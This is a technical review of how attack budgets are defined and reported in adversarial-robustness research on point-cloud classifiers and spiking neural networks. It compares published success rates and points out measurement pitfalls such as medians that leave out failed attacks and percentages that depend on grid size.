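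Their removal attack on PointNet uses max pooling. Suppose the largest value of some feature is 5, from point A, and the second largest is 3. Removing A lowers the feature to 3. If a neighbour has a value of 4.9, removing A barely matters. The attack estimates the importance of point i as

$$I_i=\sum_{j}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial h_j}\,\big(h_j^{(1)}-h_j^{(2)}\big),$$

where the sum covers the features for which i has the largest value, $f_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $h_j^{(1)}$ and $h_j^{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest values of feature j. The attack removes the most important point, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has used up its budget.

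PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.9% with 20 points removed, 78.9% with 40, and 69.3% with 100. Removing another 100 lowered it only to 67.6%. Removing up to 200 points at random had little effect on accuracy.

A limit on the number of removed points allows both scattered losses and a single large hole. On the example sphere, 200 missing points could be spread so thinly that each has a remaining neighbour about 0.11 away. If they all came from one patch, the middle of the hole would be about 0.88 from the nearest remaining point. To allow scattered losses but forbid such a hole, a tester could also limit the Hausdorff distance, measured from the original points to the altered ones.

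### What sampling and outlier filters leave

Many systems discard points before classifying a cloud, so the classifier may receive only part of the attacker's change. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks against several defences, including two simple filters. Random sampling deletes 500 points from each cloud, according to its supplement. The paper's point-adding attack uses 100 points.

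If the 100 added points are part of a cloud that totals 1,024, then 524 points remain after sampling, and each point has the same chance of being among them:

$$100\times\frac{524}{1024}\approx 51.$$

If the attacker instead adds 100 points to 1,024, the cloud has 1,124 points, and 624 remain after 500 are removed. On average, 100 × 624/1,124, or about 56, of the added points remain. The supplement doesn't specify which case applies. In both cases, the number varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 5. In the second case, the attacker would need to add about 172 points for an average of 100 of them to remain.

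Sampling roughly halves the number of added points but leaves their expected share of the cloud unchanged, because it deletes original and added points at the same rate. PointNet's accuracy against the 100 added points still rose from 0% to 81.5%. The lower count alone doesn't explain this, since Xiang and colleagues had needed only about 51 effective points. More likely, the attack searches for a small change that only just works, and losing half of a carefully arranged set of points undoes it.

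Sampling can't restore points that an attacker has removed. After an attack removes 200 of 1,024 points and sampling deletes another 500, only 324 are left. Sampling lowered DGCNN's accuracy against the removal attack from 58.1% to 24.4%. It also lowered DGCNN's accuracy on unaltered clouds from 90.1% to 79.3%, so part of that loss is unrelated to the attack.

The second filter, statistical outlier removal, measures each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that distance is unusually large. *APC* uses two neighbours and a cutoff of μ + 1.1σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances across the cloud. The attacker's own points therefore shift the cutoff. Take the example sphere again, with original points 0.11 from their neighbours, and add 100 isolated points:

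- If all 100 are 0.18 from their neighbours, the cutoff is about 0.14 and the filter deletes them all.
- If 50 are at 0.18 and 50 at 0.42, the cutoff rises to about 0.20. The filter deletes the distant 50 and keeps the rest.

In Jung and colleagues' tests, this filter raised PointNet's accuracy against added points from 0% to 80.9%. It raised accuracy against three added clusters from 0.2% to 84.3%, although points in a tight cluster have close neighbours and the filter might have been expected to keep them. But *3D-ANC* used the filter with the same settings against an attack that adds 256 points to clouds of 2,048, and PointNet's accuracy rose only from 48.7% to 50.9%. DGCNN's accuracy fell slightly. That attack heavily penalises Chamfer distance, which probably kept the new points so close to the surface that few looked like outliers.

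Reshaping the object also helps an attack survive filtering. Liu and colleagues deleted points whose average distance to ten neighbours was more than one standard deviation above the mean. On PointNet, this cut the success of their Chamfer attack, which moves individual points, from 100% to 49.3%. Success fell less for sticks (from 93.8% to 86.8%) and sinks (from 99.9% to 84.7%). The filter alone caused errors on 5.6% of the unaltered shapes, so not every failure after filtering is due to the attack.

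An attacker who expects filtering can prepare for it. When Liu and colleagues randomly dropped 524 of the 1,024 points at each step of an ℓ2 attack, the attack's success rate against PointNet with the outlier filter rose from 56.9% to 70.1%, but the same change weakened the attack on the other two networks. Jung and colleagues don't describe an attack adapted to random sampling or outlier removal, so the high accuracies they report with these filters apply to attackers who don't expect the filtering.

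### Counts in papers from 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) reports that attacks that move points have received the most attention. Recent papers on attacks that add or remove points often set the budget at a round number, such as 100 or 200 points. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares several older attacks that change only part of the cloud with a new one that moves a small set of points chosen for their combined effect.

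The table shows results for undefended networks on ModelNet40. *Less Is More* reports success rates directly. For the other two papers, the rates come from dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy and subtracting the result from 100%.

| Paper and cloud size | Change | PointNet: points, share, success | DGCNN: points, share, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, 1,024 | Points added | 100, 9.8%, 100% | 100, 9.8%, 93% |
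| Jung and colleagues, 1,024 | Three clusters added | 96, 9.4%, 99.8% | 96, 9.4%, 94% |
| Jung and colleagues, 1,024 | Influential points removed | 200, 19.5%, 59% | 200, 19.5%, 36% |
| *3D-ANC*, 2,048 | Points added | 256, 12.5%, 44% | 256, 12.5%, 69% |
| *3D-ANC*, 2,048 | Influential points removed | 200, 9.8%, 25% | 200, 9.8%, 22% |
| *Less Is More*, 1,024 | Influential points removed | 200, 19.5%, 60% | 200, 19.5%, 46% |
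| *Less Is More*, 1,024 | Random points removed | 413, 40.3%, 53% | 689, 67.3%, 40% |
| *Less Is More*, 1,024 | Sticks | 210, 20.5%, 84% | 500, 48.8%, 74% |
| *Less Is More*, 1,024 | Points moved by the new attack | 34, 3.3%, 100% | 62, 6.1%, 100% |

All three papers remove 200 points. Against PointNet, the success rate is about 60% in both papers that use 1,024-point clouds and 25% in *3D-ANC*, whose clouds are twice as large. Removing a smaller share of the points may explain the lower rate, but the attack's settings also matter. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 attack also removed 200 of 1,024 points against PointNet, and its success rate by the same calculation was only 24%.

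In *Less Is More*, removing the 200 points with the lowest influence scores succeeded against PointNet 57.8% of the time, almost as often as removing the 200 with the highest. Losing a fifth of the cloud doesn't seem enough to explain this odd result, since Zhang and colleagues found PointNet robust to random losses of that size. The scores may be a poor guide to which points matter.

The networks also rank differently under different operations. In Jung and colleagues' tests, PointNet++ still classified 84.4% of shapes correctly with 100 points added, compared with 0% for PointNet and 6.7% for DGCNN. With three clusters instead, PointNet++'s accuracy fell to 15.6%, although the clusters contained four fewer points in total.

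## How is a budget set when the attacker changes event counts or flips spikes?

Spiking networks can classify both photographs and event-camera recordings, and the budget depends on which input the attacker changes. A photograph consists of brightness values, so researchers reuse the image radii of 2/255 and 8/255. An integer event grid holds event counts, and the same radii may allow a change of less than one event. In a binary event grid, the attacker can only flip cells, so the budget is a number of flips.

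### Image radii on spiking networks

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs at both image radii. The attack in the table, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that raises the network's loss, then brings every pixel back within the radius. The results are for PGD with the paper's own surrogate gradient.

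| Network and coding | Clean accuracy | Success at 2/255, 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 2/255, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, direct | 94.72% | 69.62%, 100% | 28.8%, 0% |
| ResNet18, direct, adversarially trained | 90.65% | 10.68%, 62.16% | 81.0%, 34.3% |
| VGG11, direct | 94.08% | 39.20%, 99.71% | 57.2%, 0.3% |
| ResNet18, Poisson | 76.98% | 8.22%, 39.98% | 70.7%, 46.2% |

Each robust accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. The attack success rates must exclude images that the network already got wrong, because the Poisson network misclassified 23% of images without any attack, while the success rate of attacks on it was only 8.22%.

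At 8/255, the attack nearly always succeeds against the ordinary ResNet18 and VGG11, so they look equally weak. At 2/255, VGG11 has about twice the robust accuracy of ResNet18. A tester who used only the larger radius would miss this difference.

The adversarially trained network learned from images that PGD had altered at 2/255. It resisted the same kind of attack well at that radius but much less well at 8/255. Some other attacks succeeded more often at 2/255, so the 10.68% attack success rate is a lower limit on how often the network can fail at that radius.

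Under direct coding, the network receives the same altered image at all four time steps. Altering each copy separately would give the attacker four times as many values to change at the same radius, but direct coding doesn't allow it. Under Poisson coding, the radius limits the change in brightness, and brightness only sets the probability of a spike. Brightening a pixel by 8/255 raises its chance of a spike at each step by about 3 percentage points, which adds an average of about 0.13 spikes over four steps.

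This may partly explain why the Poisson network kept the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 despite having the lowest clean accuracy. The random spikes also make gradients noisier, so the attack may have searched less effectively. In either case, an image radius applied before Poisson coding doesn't limit changes to the spikes that reach the network, any of which can flip between 0 and 1.

### What 8/255 means for event counts

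Lun and colleagues also applied both radii to integer grids from CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings made from CIFAR-10 images. With the same surrogate gradient, PGD succeeded 10.15% of the time at 2/255 and 44.54% at 8/255. They don't explain how they scale the counts or whether they round them after the attack. The table shows what the two radii would mean under different scalings.

| Scaling of the counts | 2/255, in events | 8/255, in events | Whole-event changes allowed |
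|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.03 | None |
| Divided by a largest count of 20 | 0.16 | 0.63 | None |
| Divided by a largest count of 40 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 1, at 8/255 only |
| Divided by 255 | 2 | 8 | Up to 2 at 2/255, up to 8 at 8/255 |

If researchers divide event counts by the largest count, that count must be at least 32 for a radius of 8/255 to allow a change of one whole event, and at least 128 for a radius of 2/255. The attack had some success at both radii, so it can't have used unscaled counts and kept them whole. Either the altered grids contained fractions of events, which no event camera could record, or the scaling let the radius allow a change of at least one event.

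Rounding after the attack can also push the change over the budget. With a largest count of 20, the attack could raise a cell by 0.63 events, which becomes one full event when rounded to the nearest whole number. One event is 0.05 on the scaled grid, which exceeds the radius of 0.031. To stay within the budget, the tester has to round back towards the original count.

Yu and colleagues describe attacks on integer grids as essentially image attacks reused under an ℓ∞ radius. Their one-step formula clips results to between 0 and 1, which suits pixels and scaled counts but would reduce a raw count of three events to one. For comparison with their own defence, they also trained networks on integer grids against ℓ∞ attacks with radii of 0.4 and 0.5. These radii are about 13 and 16 times 8/255, but on unscaled counts they allow each cell to change by less than one event.

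An ℓ∞ radius of one event would be a very loose budget. It limits each cell separately, so the attacker could add an event to every one of the 327,680 cells in a CIFAR10-DVS grid. An ℓ1 limit avoids this by capping the sum of the changes across all cells. Yu and colleagues used ℓ1 limits of 10,000 and 14,000 for two of their comparison networks. On unscaled whole counts, a limit of 10,000 means the attacker can add or remove up to 10,000 events in total.

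Rounding also makes the search harder. Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, point out that PGD loses small changes if it rounds its input after every step. A change of 0.1 is rounded back to zero, so the next step starts from the same place. Their version of PGD adds up the steps in a fractional copy of the input and gives the network only a rounded copy.

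They used this version for adversarial training on binary data, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. The radius applies to the fractional copy, where it lets every cell reach the point between 0 and 1 at which rounding switches, so it doesn't usefully limit the number of flips. If it were applied directly to a binary grid, a radius below 1 would forbid every change.

### Scoring, selecting and trimming flips

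A budget for a binary grid is usually a maximum number of flips, and the attacker must choose which cells to flip. The attacker can't try every combination, since a grid of 327,680 cells has more than 50 billion pairs alone. Yu and colleagues describe a common pattern in which an attack scores the cells, selects some within the budget, and then keeps or flips each selected cell so that the grid stays valid.

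Lun and colleagues' sparse dynamic attack scores cells twice. Its loss is the margin between the correct class's score and the best wrong class's score, and the attack succeeds when this reaches zero. For a cell with value $x_i$ (0 or 1), the only possible change is $1-2x_i$, which is +1 for an empty cell and −1 for a full one. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin at that cell, then

$$\text{estimated change in margin}=g_i\,(1-2x_i).$$

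With a gradient of −0.4, filling an empty cell should lower the margin by 0.4, while emptying a full cell should raise it by 0.4. Only the empty cell is therefore a candidate for flipping.

The estimate is rough because a gradient describes tiny changes and a flip is a large one. The attack therefore separately flips each of the cells with the largest gradients and runs the network to measure the actual change in the margin. It keeps the flips that lower the margin. The first round tests 10 cells, and each later round tests 10 more than the one before, until the network misclassifies the recording. Twelve rounds test 780 cells in total.

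Some of these flips are unnecessary. The attack ranks them by their measured effect and uses a binary search to quickly find how many of the weakest it can undo before the network becomes correct again. The remaining flips are enough to fool the network, but a smaller set might also work, because the attack only tries undoing flips in one order.

On CIFAR10-DVS, removing unnecessary flips lowered the median number of flips from 389.5 to 351.5 and raised the success rate below 800 flips from 75% to 78%. All the improvements together raised that rate to 82%, compared with 69% using gradient scores alone. The network and the budget were the same throughout.

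SpikeFool, which Büchel and colleagues introduced, instead chooses cells by treating the boundary between two classes as locally flat and finding the few cells whose changes would carry the input across it. It rounds those changes to whole numbers, then repeats the process from the new position. A minimum step size keeps the changes from becoming too small to trigger any spikes. Without that minimum, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 recordings from N-MNIST, a set of event-camera recordings of handwritten digits.

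SpikeFool searches for a small change instead of working within a fixed budget, and the number of spikes it flips depends on its settings. On gesture recordings, one setting succeeded every time with a median of 311 flips, while the sparsest setting succeeded 97.61% of the time with a median of 116.

### Results below 200 flips, below 800 flips and without a limit

Lun and colleagues tested four attacks on 100 correctly classified recordings from each of three datasets. They divided each recording into 10 time bins and counted an attack as a failure if it needed more than 500 iterations. For their own attack, this cap limits running time more than the number of flips, because 256 iterations are enough to test as many cells as the larger grids contain.

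The table gives success rates with fewer than 200 flips, with fewer than 800 flips and with no limit, followed by the median number of flips in the unlimited test. For the two limited tests, it shows each attack's best result among four ways of estimating gradients.

| Attack | N-MNIST | DVS-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCG | 0%, 34%, 91%; 1,162 | 0%, 2%, 100%; 7,587 | 0%, 4%, 100%; 2,191 |
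| SpikeFool | 15%, 93%, 97%; 356 | 3%, 16%, 69%; 1,908 | 19%, 70%, 100%; 491 |
| GSAttack | 0%, 0%, 91%; 2,905 | 0%, 0%, 71%; 8,522 | 0%, 0%, 65%; 8,741 |
| Sparse dynamic attack | 63%, 99%, 100%; 171 | 21%, 52%, 100%; 770 | 38%, 82%, 100%; 303 |

SCG turns gradients into spikes by random sampling, and neither it nor GSAttack is specifically designed to keep the number of flips low. This helps explain why SCG beats SpikeFool on gestures only when flips are unlimited. The unlimited test shows whether the attack can find any misclassified grid, while the limited tests measure how often a small change is enough.

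The gap between attacks also depends on the size of the limit. On N-MNIST, SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack have success rates of 93% and 99% below 800 flips, but 15% and 63% below 200. Lun and colleagues don't explain why they chose 200 and 800. With only 100 recordings per dataset, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

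An unlimited test can also hide the effect of a defence. Büchel and colleagues adversarially trained several networks on gestures and then attacked them with SpikeFool. Its success rate was 98.19% against the ordinary network and 97.65% against one of the trained networks, which suggests that training did almost nothing. But the median number of flips rose from 438 to 1,434. Below any limit between those two numbers, the attack would have succeeded on at least half of the inputs for the ordinary network and no more than half for the trained one. (Training also lowered clean accuracy, from 79.23% to 75.27%.)

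### Averages that leave out failed attacks

Lun and colleagues record the number of flips only when an attack succeeds, so their means and medians leave out the recordings that were hardest to attack. SpikeFool's median of 1,908 flips on gestures covers only the 69 of 100 recordings on which it worked. The attack therefore succeeded within 1,908 flips on about 35 of the 100 recordings, not half.

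Leaving failed attacks out of the median number of flips can make a poor attack look efficient. In one experiment on CIFAR10-DVS, Lun and colleagues varied the number of cells that their attack tests in each round. With the number fixed at 10, the attack needed a median of 12.5 flips but succeeded on only 12% of recordings. With it fixed at 100, the median was 309.5 and every attack succeeded. The first median was lower because the attack failed on the difficult recordings, which were then left out.

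An attack that succeeds more often can also have a higher mean number of flips. On CIFAR10-DVS recordings divided into 20 bins, the sparse dynamic attack succeeded 89% of the time with a mean of 4,905 flips, while SpikeFool succeeded 72% of the time with a mean of 3,733. The means exclude failed attacks, and Lun and colleagues attribute the higher mean of their sparse dynamic attack to its successes on difficult recordings where SpikeFool failed.

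Büchel and colleagues treat the number of flips in a failed attack as undefined. When their version of PGD failed on more than half of the N-MNIST recordings, they reported the median as undefined too. This suggests that they ranked failures above all successes, because a median of the successes alone would still exist. With this ranking, the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. A mean could include failures only if each one were given an arbitrary value.

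### Shares of cells and shares of spikes

Papers often convert flips into percentages to show how small a change is. Lun and colleagues describe their limit of 800 flips on CIFAR10-DVS as 0.24% of the input pixels, meaning the cells of the grid. Most of those cells are probably empty, so 800 flips would be a larger percentage of the spike count.

Yu and colleagues use the same three datasets with 10 time bins, and their percentages allow an estimate of the number of spikes per recording. They report that changing 4,000 spikes affects 3.84% of the spikes in CIFAR10-DVS, which implies 4,000 / 0.0384 ≈ 104,000 spikes per recording. Changing 4,000 spikes affects 2.45% in DVS-Gesture, and changing 400 affects 14.2% in N-MNIST.

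| Dataset | Grid cells | Estimated spikes | 800 flips: share of cells, of spikes | Median of the sparse dynamic attack: share of cells, of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 23,120 | 2,800 | 3.5%, 28% | 0.74%, 6.1% |
| DVS-Gesture | 327,680 | 163,000 | 0.24%, 0.5% | 0.23%, 0.5% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 327,680 | 104,000 | 0.24%, 0.8% | 0.09%, 0.3% |

A limit of 800 flips is therefore small for CIFAR10-DVS but large for N-MNIST, where it equals more than a quarter of the original spikes. Even the limit of 200 flips is about 7% of the spikes in N-MNIST, which partly explains the high success rates on that dataset below 800 flips.

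The spike estimates are approximate because Yu and colleagues don't specify whether their percentages refer to occupied cells or to individual events, several of which can fall in one cell. If they mean occupied cells, about half of the gesture grid would be occupied, which seems high for a camera that records only changes. If they mean individual events, fewer cells are occupied, and 800 flips are a larger share of them than the table shows.

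"Share of spikes" is also a loose description, because many flips create new spikes instead of changing existing ones. In one N-MNIST experiment by Büchel and colleagues, SpikeFool added an average of 214 spikes per recording and removed 7.6, so the ratio of flips to original spikes was close to the percentage increase in spikes.

The two percentages differ by a factor that depends only on how full the grid is:

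$$\frac{\text{flips}}{\text{spikes}}=\frac{\text{flips}}{\text{cells}}\times\frac{\text{cells}}{\text{spikes}} .$$

When a grid is nearly empty, the same change can be a far larger percentage of the spikes than of the cells. Büchel and colleagues also tested SpikeFool on a neuromorphic chip, using 200-millisecond pieces of gesture recordings divided into 100 bins. The successful attacks added a median of 903 spikes, a median increase of 9.3%. At the dataset's usual resolution, this grid has about 3.3 million cells, and 903 is less than 0.03% of them, which makes the percentage of spikes more than 300 times the percentage of cells.

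A budget can be a fixed fraction of the input's spikes, so recordings with more spikes allow more flips. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) describes a 2018 attack that limits the number of changed spikes this way.

### A percentage that shrinks with finer bins

Raptis and Stratigopoulos measure the size of a perturbation as a percentage of the cells in the input grid, although they describe it as the percentage of input spikes that the attack flips. Their formula divides the number of flips by the size of the grid, and their table of "input spikes size" gives the number of cells. For N-MNIST, that is 2 polarities × 34 × 34 pixels × 300 time steps of one millisecond, or 693,600.

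They use these percentages to compare their attack with SpikeFool. Multiplying each percentage by its grid size recovers the number of flips.

| Dataset and attack | Cells in the calculation | Reported percentage | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, their attack | 693,600 | 0.0305% | 212 (mean) |
| N-MNIST, SpikeFool | 138,720 | 0.1845% | 256 (median) |
| Gestures, their attack | 47,513,600 | 0.0018% | 855 (mean) |
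| Gestures, SpikeFool | 4,751,360 | 0.0024% to 0.0065% | 116 to 311 (median) |

On N-MNIST, SpikeFool's reported percentage is six times that of the new attack, but it flips only 1.2 times as many spikes. Most of the gap comes from the size of the time bins, because a grid with one-millisecond steps has five times as many cells. On gestures, the new attack has the lowest percentage but changes about three to seven times as many cells as the other attacks.

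Raptis and Stratigopoulos also use the wrong grid to calculate the SpikeFool percentages for gestures. They assume 145 time bins, but Büchel and colleagues used 20 for those results. At the usual resolution, 20 bins give 655,360 cells, which raises the percentages to between 0.018% and 0.047%.

Comparing the raw numbers of flips isn't entirely fair either, because the new attack worked on 1.45-second recordings and SpikeFool on 0.2-second pieces. Per second of recording, the new attack made about 590 flips, compared with 580 to 1,555 for SpikeFool, depending on its settings. The networks also differed, and one attack's count is a mean while the other's is a median, so these results don't establish which attack needs the smaller change.

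Small percentages can be just as misleading for a universal attack, which adds one fixed pattern of spikes to every input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report a pattern that fooled their gesture network 87.66% of the time with a perturbation of 0.079%. In a grid of 47.5 million cells, that is about 37,500 spikes, or 44 times as many as their attack on individual recordings changed on average. (Where the pattern overlaps existing spikes it changes nothing, so the number of flips may be somewhat lower.)

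### The same number of flips with different time bins

Lun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10-DVS with 5, 10 and 20 bins suggest that attacks need different shares of cells on different grids, which makes a budget given as a share harder to apply from one grid to another. The table shows the results for the sparse dynamic attack.

| Time bins | Cells | Success below 200, below 800 flips | Success without a limit | Median flips | Median as a share of cells |
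|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 163,840 | 77%, 100% | 100% | 86.5 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 327,680 | 38%, 82% | 100% | 303 | 0.09% |
| 20 | 655,360 | 5%, 13% | 89% | 2,570 | 0.39% |

When the number of bins increased from 5 to 20, the grid grew 4-fold and the median number of flips grew about 30-fold. The true increase is greater, because the median for 20 bins leaves out the 11% of attacks that failed. Doubling the budget whenever the number of bins doubles would therefore not keep the test equally difficult.

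One likely reason is that each bin is one time step for the network, so a flip changes one input for a fifth of the running time with 5 bins but only a twentieth with 20. The networks also differed in clean accuracy (76.5% with 5 bins and 82.4% with 20), so the number of bins may not account for the whole effect.

The attack's success rate also depends on how much the neurons leak. On CIFAR10-DVS with 10 bins, using the same budget and grid, the attack succeeded with fewer than 200 flips on 27% of recordings when each neuron kept a quarter of its potential from one step to the next, and on 67% when it kept all of it.

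SpikeFool's results on gestures differ widely between two test setups. In Büchel and colleagues' main comparison of attacks, it succeeded at least 97.61% of the time in each of its three settings, with medians of 116 to 311 flips. In Lun and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 69% of the time with a median of 1,908 flips. Büchel and colleagues used short pieces of recordings in 20 bins and neurons without a leak, while Lun and colleagues used 10 bins and leaky neurons. The attack's settings may have differed too. A limit of 800 flips would be generous in the first setup but tight in the second.

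### Flips and raw events

The same change can take a different number of edits in the camera's list of events than in the grid a program makes by sorting those events into bins. Suppose a cell of a binary grid covers three events. Emptying it takes three deletions from the list but only one flip in the grid. Filling an empty cell takes one added event or one flip. Adding ten more events to the full cell doesn't change the grid.

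A budget for raw events therefore has to limit the number of events added and deleted, which can't be calculated from the number of flips alone. The two numbers can be equal if an attack only adds spikes, but the number of edited events is higher if the attack empties cells that contain several events.

Büchel and colleagues had to convert the altered grids back into event lists for their chip experiments, because the chip receives individual events. They compared the original and altered grids and inserted an event into the original list for each added spike. They ignored removed spikes because SpikeFool removed so few. On the chip, the attack fooled the network on 88.05% of 777 samples, compared with 93.28% in simulation. Büchel and colleagues suggest that the chip's limited precision and throughput may explain the difference, and note that the conversion loses information.

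Some attacks labeled "raw-event attacks" choose their changes in a grid instead of editing the list of events. Yu and colleagues use the label for two of these, SpikeFool and the sparse dynamic attack. Lun and colleagues say that GSAttack does alter the raw events, but they count its changes in grid cells. Its success rate is 0% below 800 flips, so it changes many cells, but we can't infer from this how many events it adds or deletes.

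## How is a budget set when the attacker only shifts spikes in time?

An attacker can keep every spike in a recording and change only when it occurs. Flip budgets suit this attack poorly because they ignore how far a spike moves. In an earlier paper, *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks that rely on precise spike times are harder to attack, but they tested them with image attacks, such as one with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and with random deletion of spikes. Yu and colleagues limit the time shifts themselves, in three ways.

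### Three limits on retiming

In this threat model, each pixel and polarity has its own line of time bins, and a spike can only move along its line. For a spike in bin s of line j, the attacker picks a whole number $\delta_{s,j}$ and moves the spike to bin $s+\delta_{s,j}$. The spike must stay within the recording, and two spikes on the same line can't share a bin. The attacker can't create, delete or resize spikes. The number of spikes on each line therefore stays the same, so a check that only counts spikes per pixel can't detect the attack.

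The budget is one of these limits:

- largest shift of any spike: $B_\infty(\varepsilon):\ \max_{s,j}|\delta_{s,j}|\le\varepsilon$
- total shift: $B_1(\varepsilon):\ \sum_{s,j}|\delta_{s,j}|\le\varepsilon$
- number of spikes moved: $B_0(\varepsilon):\ \#\{(s,j):\delta_{s,j}\neq 0\}\le\varepsilon$

B∞ and B1 are measured in bins, and B0 in spikes. On an integer grid, the attack moves all the events in a cell together, and this counts as one move however many there are.

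Take a line of ten bins with spikes in bins 2, 3 and 8. The table shows what five changes to it cost.

| Change | Largest shift | Total shift | Spikes moved | Grid cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 1, 3 to 4, 8 to 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 to 3, 3 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Moving one spike usually changes two cells, so a budget of 1,000 moves can change up to 2,000 cells and isn't equivalent to a budget of 1,000 flips. The total is smaller when a spike moves into a bin another spike has just left, as in the fourth row.

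The last two rows produce the same grid, with spikes in bins 3, 4 and 8, although one takes two moves and the other takes one. Spikes on a binary grid are indistinguishable, so comparing the original and altered grids shows only the smallest number of moves that could turn one into the other.

### Why a shift of one bin is the loosest budget

Counting the original, the attacker can turn the example line into 18 different grids with B∞ = 1, 5 with B1 = 1, and 22 with B0 = 1, so B0, the limit on the number of spikes moved, is the loosest of the three for a single line. For a recording with a hundred such lines, B1 = 1 allows 401 grids and B0 = 1 allows 2,101, because the whole recording shares one move. B∞ = 1 allows 18¹⁰⁰, a number with 126 digits, because each spike has its own allowance.

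Limiting only how far each spike moves also allows a large total shift in real recordings. A DVS-Gesture recording has an estimated 163,000 spikes. With B∞ = 1, each spike may move one bin if there is room, for a total shift of up to 163,000 bins. The largest B1 budget Yu and colleagues used in their main tests on binary grids was 8,000, about a twentieth of that.

The attacks had full access to the model, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Each recording was divided into ten bins. The tests used every correctly classified test recording from DVS-Gesture, as well as 1,000 recordings from N-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR10-DVS. The table gives the success rates against ResNet18 on binary grids.

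| Dataset | B∞ = 1 | B1 | B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 100% | 69.2% at 500, 97.4% at 750, 100% at 1,000 | 78.9% at 200, 100% at 300, 100% at 400 |
| DVS-Gesture | 98.9% | 52.6% at 2,000, 84.7% at 4,000, 99.6% at 8,000 | 27.7% at 1,000, 67.9% at 2,000, 98.5% at 4,000 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 51% at 2,000, 77% at 4,000, 97% at 8,000 | 26% at 1,000, 42% at 2,000, 80% at 4,000 |

On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack succeeds 100% of the time at B∞ = 1, 51% at B1 = 2,000 and 26% at B0 = 1,000. These recordings have roughly 104,000 spikes, so B∞ = 1 allows up to about 50 times the total shift of B1 = 2,000, and B0 = 1,000 lets the attacker move about one spike in a hundred. Raising B∞ to 2 or 3 adds little information, because the success rate is already close to 100% at B∞ = 1, the smallest possible value. The lowest success rate at B∞ = 1 on any binary grid was 92.1%, for SpikingResformer on gestures.

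In their abstract, Yu and colleagues highlight a much smaller change, reporting success above 90% on DVS-Gesture while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. At B0 = 2,000, or about 1.2% of the spikes, the attack passes 90% on SpikingResformer (90.9%) but not on VGGSNN (87.2%) or ResNet18 (67.9%). It exceeds 98% on all three at 4,000 moves, but that is 2.45% of the spikes.

### Failures of the search

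The attack keeps a probability for every possible shift of every spike and adjusts them using gradients. Before each run of the network, it places the spikes in order of probability, skipping any move that would break a rule, until the budget runs out. The network therefore only receives grids that the threat model permits. The method is greedy, and Yu and colleagues don't claim it finds the best attack. They say it often moves fewer spikes than B0 allows.

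The attack misses some perturbations that would succeed. B0 limits how many spikes move, and B1 limits the sum of their shifts. Shifts that add up to at most 2,000 bins can move at most 2,000 spikes, so B0 = 2,000 permits everything that B1 = 2,000 permits, and its success rate should be at least as high. On CIFAR10-DVS, however, the attack on ResNet18 succeeded 42% of the time at B0 = 2,000 and 51% at B1 = 2,000. If both tests used the same 100 recordings, at least 51% of them have a successful attack within B0 = 2,000.

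Details of the search can matter as much as the budget. For VGGSNN on binary gestures, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time at B1 = 8,000, but 76.6% without a penalty that keeps the probabilities close to the budget during the search. The attacker's goal also matters, since the attack succeeded 57.3% of the time at the same budget when it had to produce one particular wrong class.

### Integer grids resist retiming better

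On integer grids, the same budgets usually produce fewer successes. The table compares the two formats for VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture.

| Budget | Binary grid | Integer grid |
|---|---|---|
| B∞ = 1 | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| B1 = 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 | 53.3%, 89.8%, 98.5% | 14.7%, 31.9%, 55.0% |
| B0 = 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 | 55.8%, 87.2%, 98.9% | 21.6%, 40.7%, 67.4% |

The networks were about equally accurate without an attack (95.14% on binary grids and 94.79% on integer grids), so clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The budgets don't favour the attacker on binary grids either, because one move on an integer grid can shift several events. The attacker may therefore have shifted more events on integer grids and still succeeded less often.

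This greater robustness under B1 and B0 has exceptions, although Yu and colleagues describe it as consistent. On N-MNIST, 200 moves fooled ResNet18 78.9% of the time on binary grids and 86.1% on integer grids. On CIFAR10-DVS, attacks with B1 = 8,000 fooled SpikingResformer 100% of the time in both formats.

Their explanation is that a network trained on binary grids learns from whether a spike is present in a bin, so moving a lone spike switches that signal off in one place and on in another. Counts change more gradually from one bin to the next. They add a mathematical argument based on normalisation, in which a network divides its internal signals by their standard deviation, σ. They derive an upper limit on the effect of a retiming that is proportional to

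$$\frac{\|\Delta X\|_2}{\sigma},$$

where ΔX is the change to the grid. They argue that σ is larger for integer grids, so the same change has less effect.

This argument is incomplete, because the same number of moves can produce a ΔX of different sizes. Moving a single spike to an empty bin gives ‖ΔX‖₂ = √2, while moving a cell that holds five events gives 5√2. The larger numerator could cancel the larger σ. An upper limit also doesn't determine how large the effect is. The measured success rates are better evidence than this derivation that integer grids are more robust.

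### Training networks against retiming

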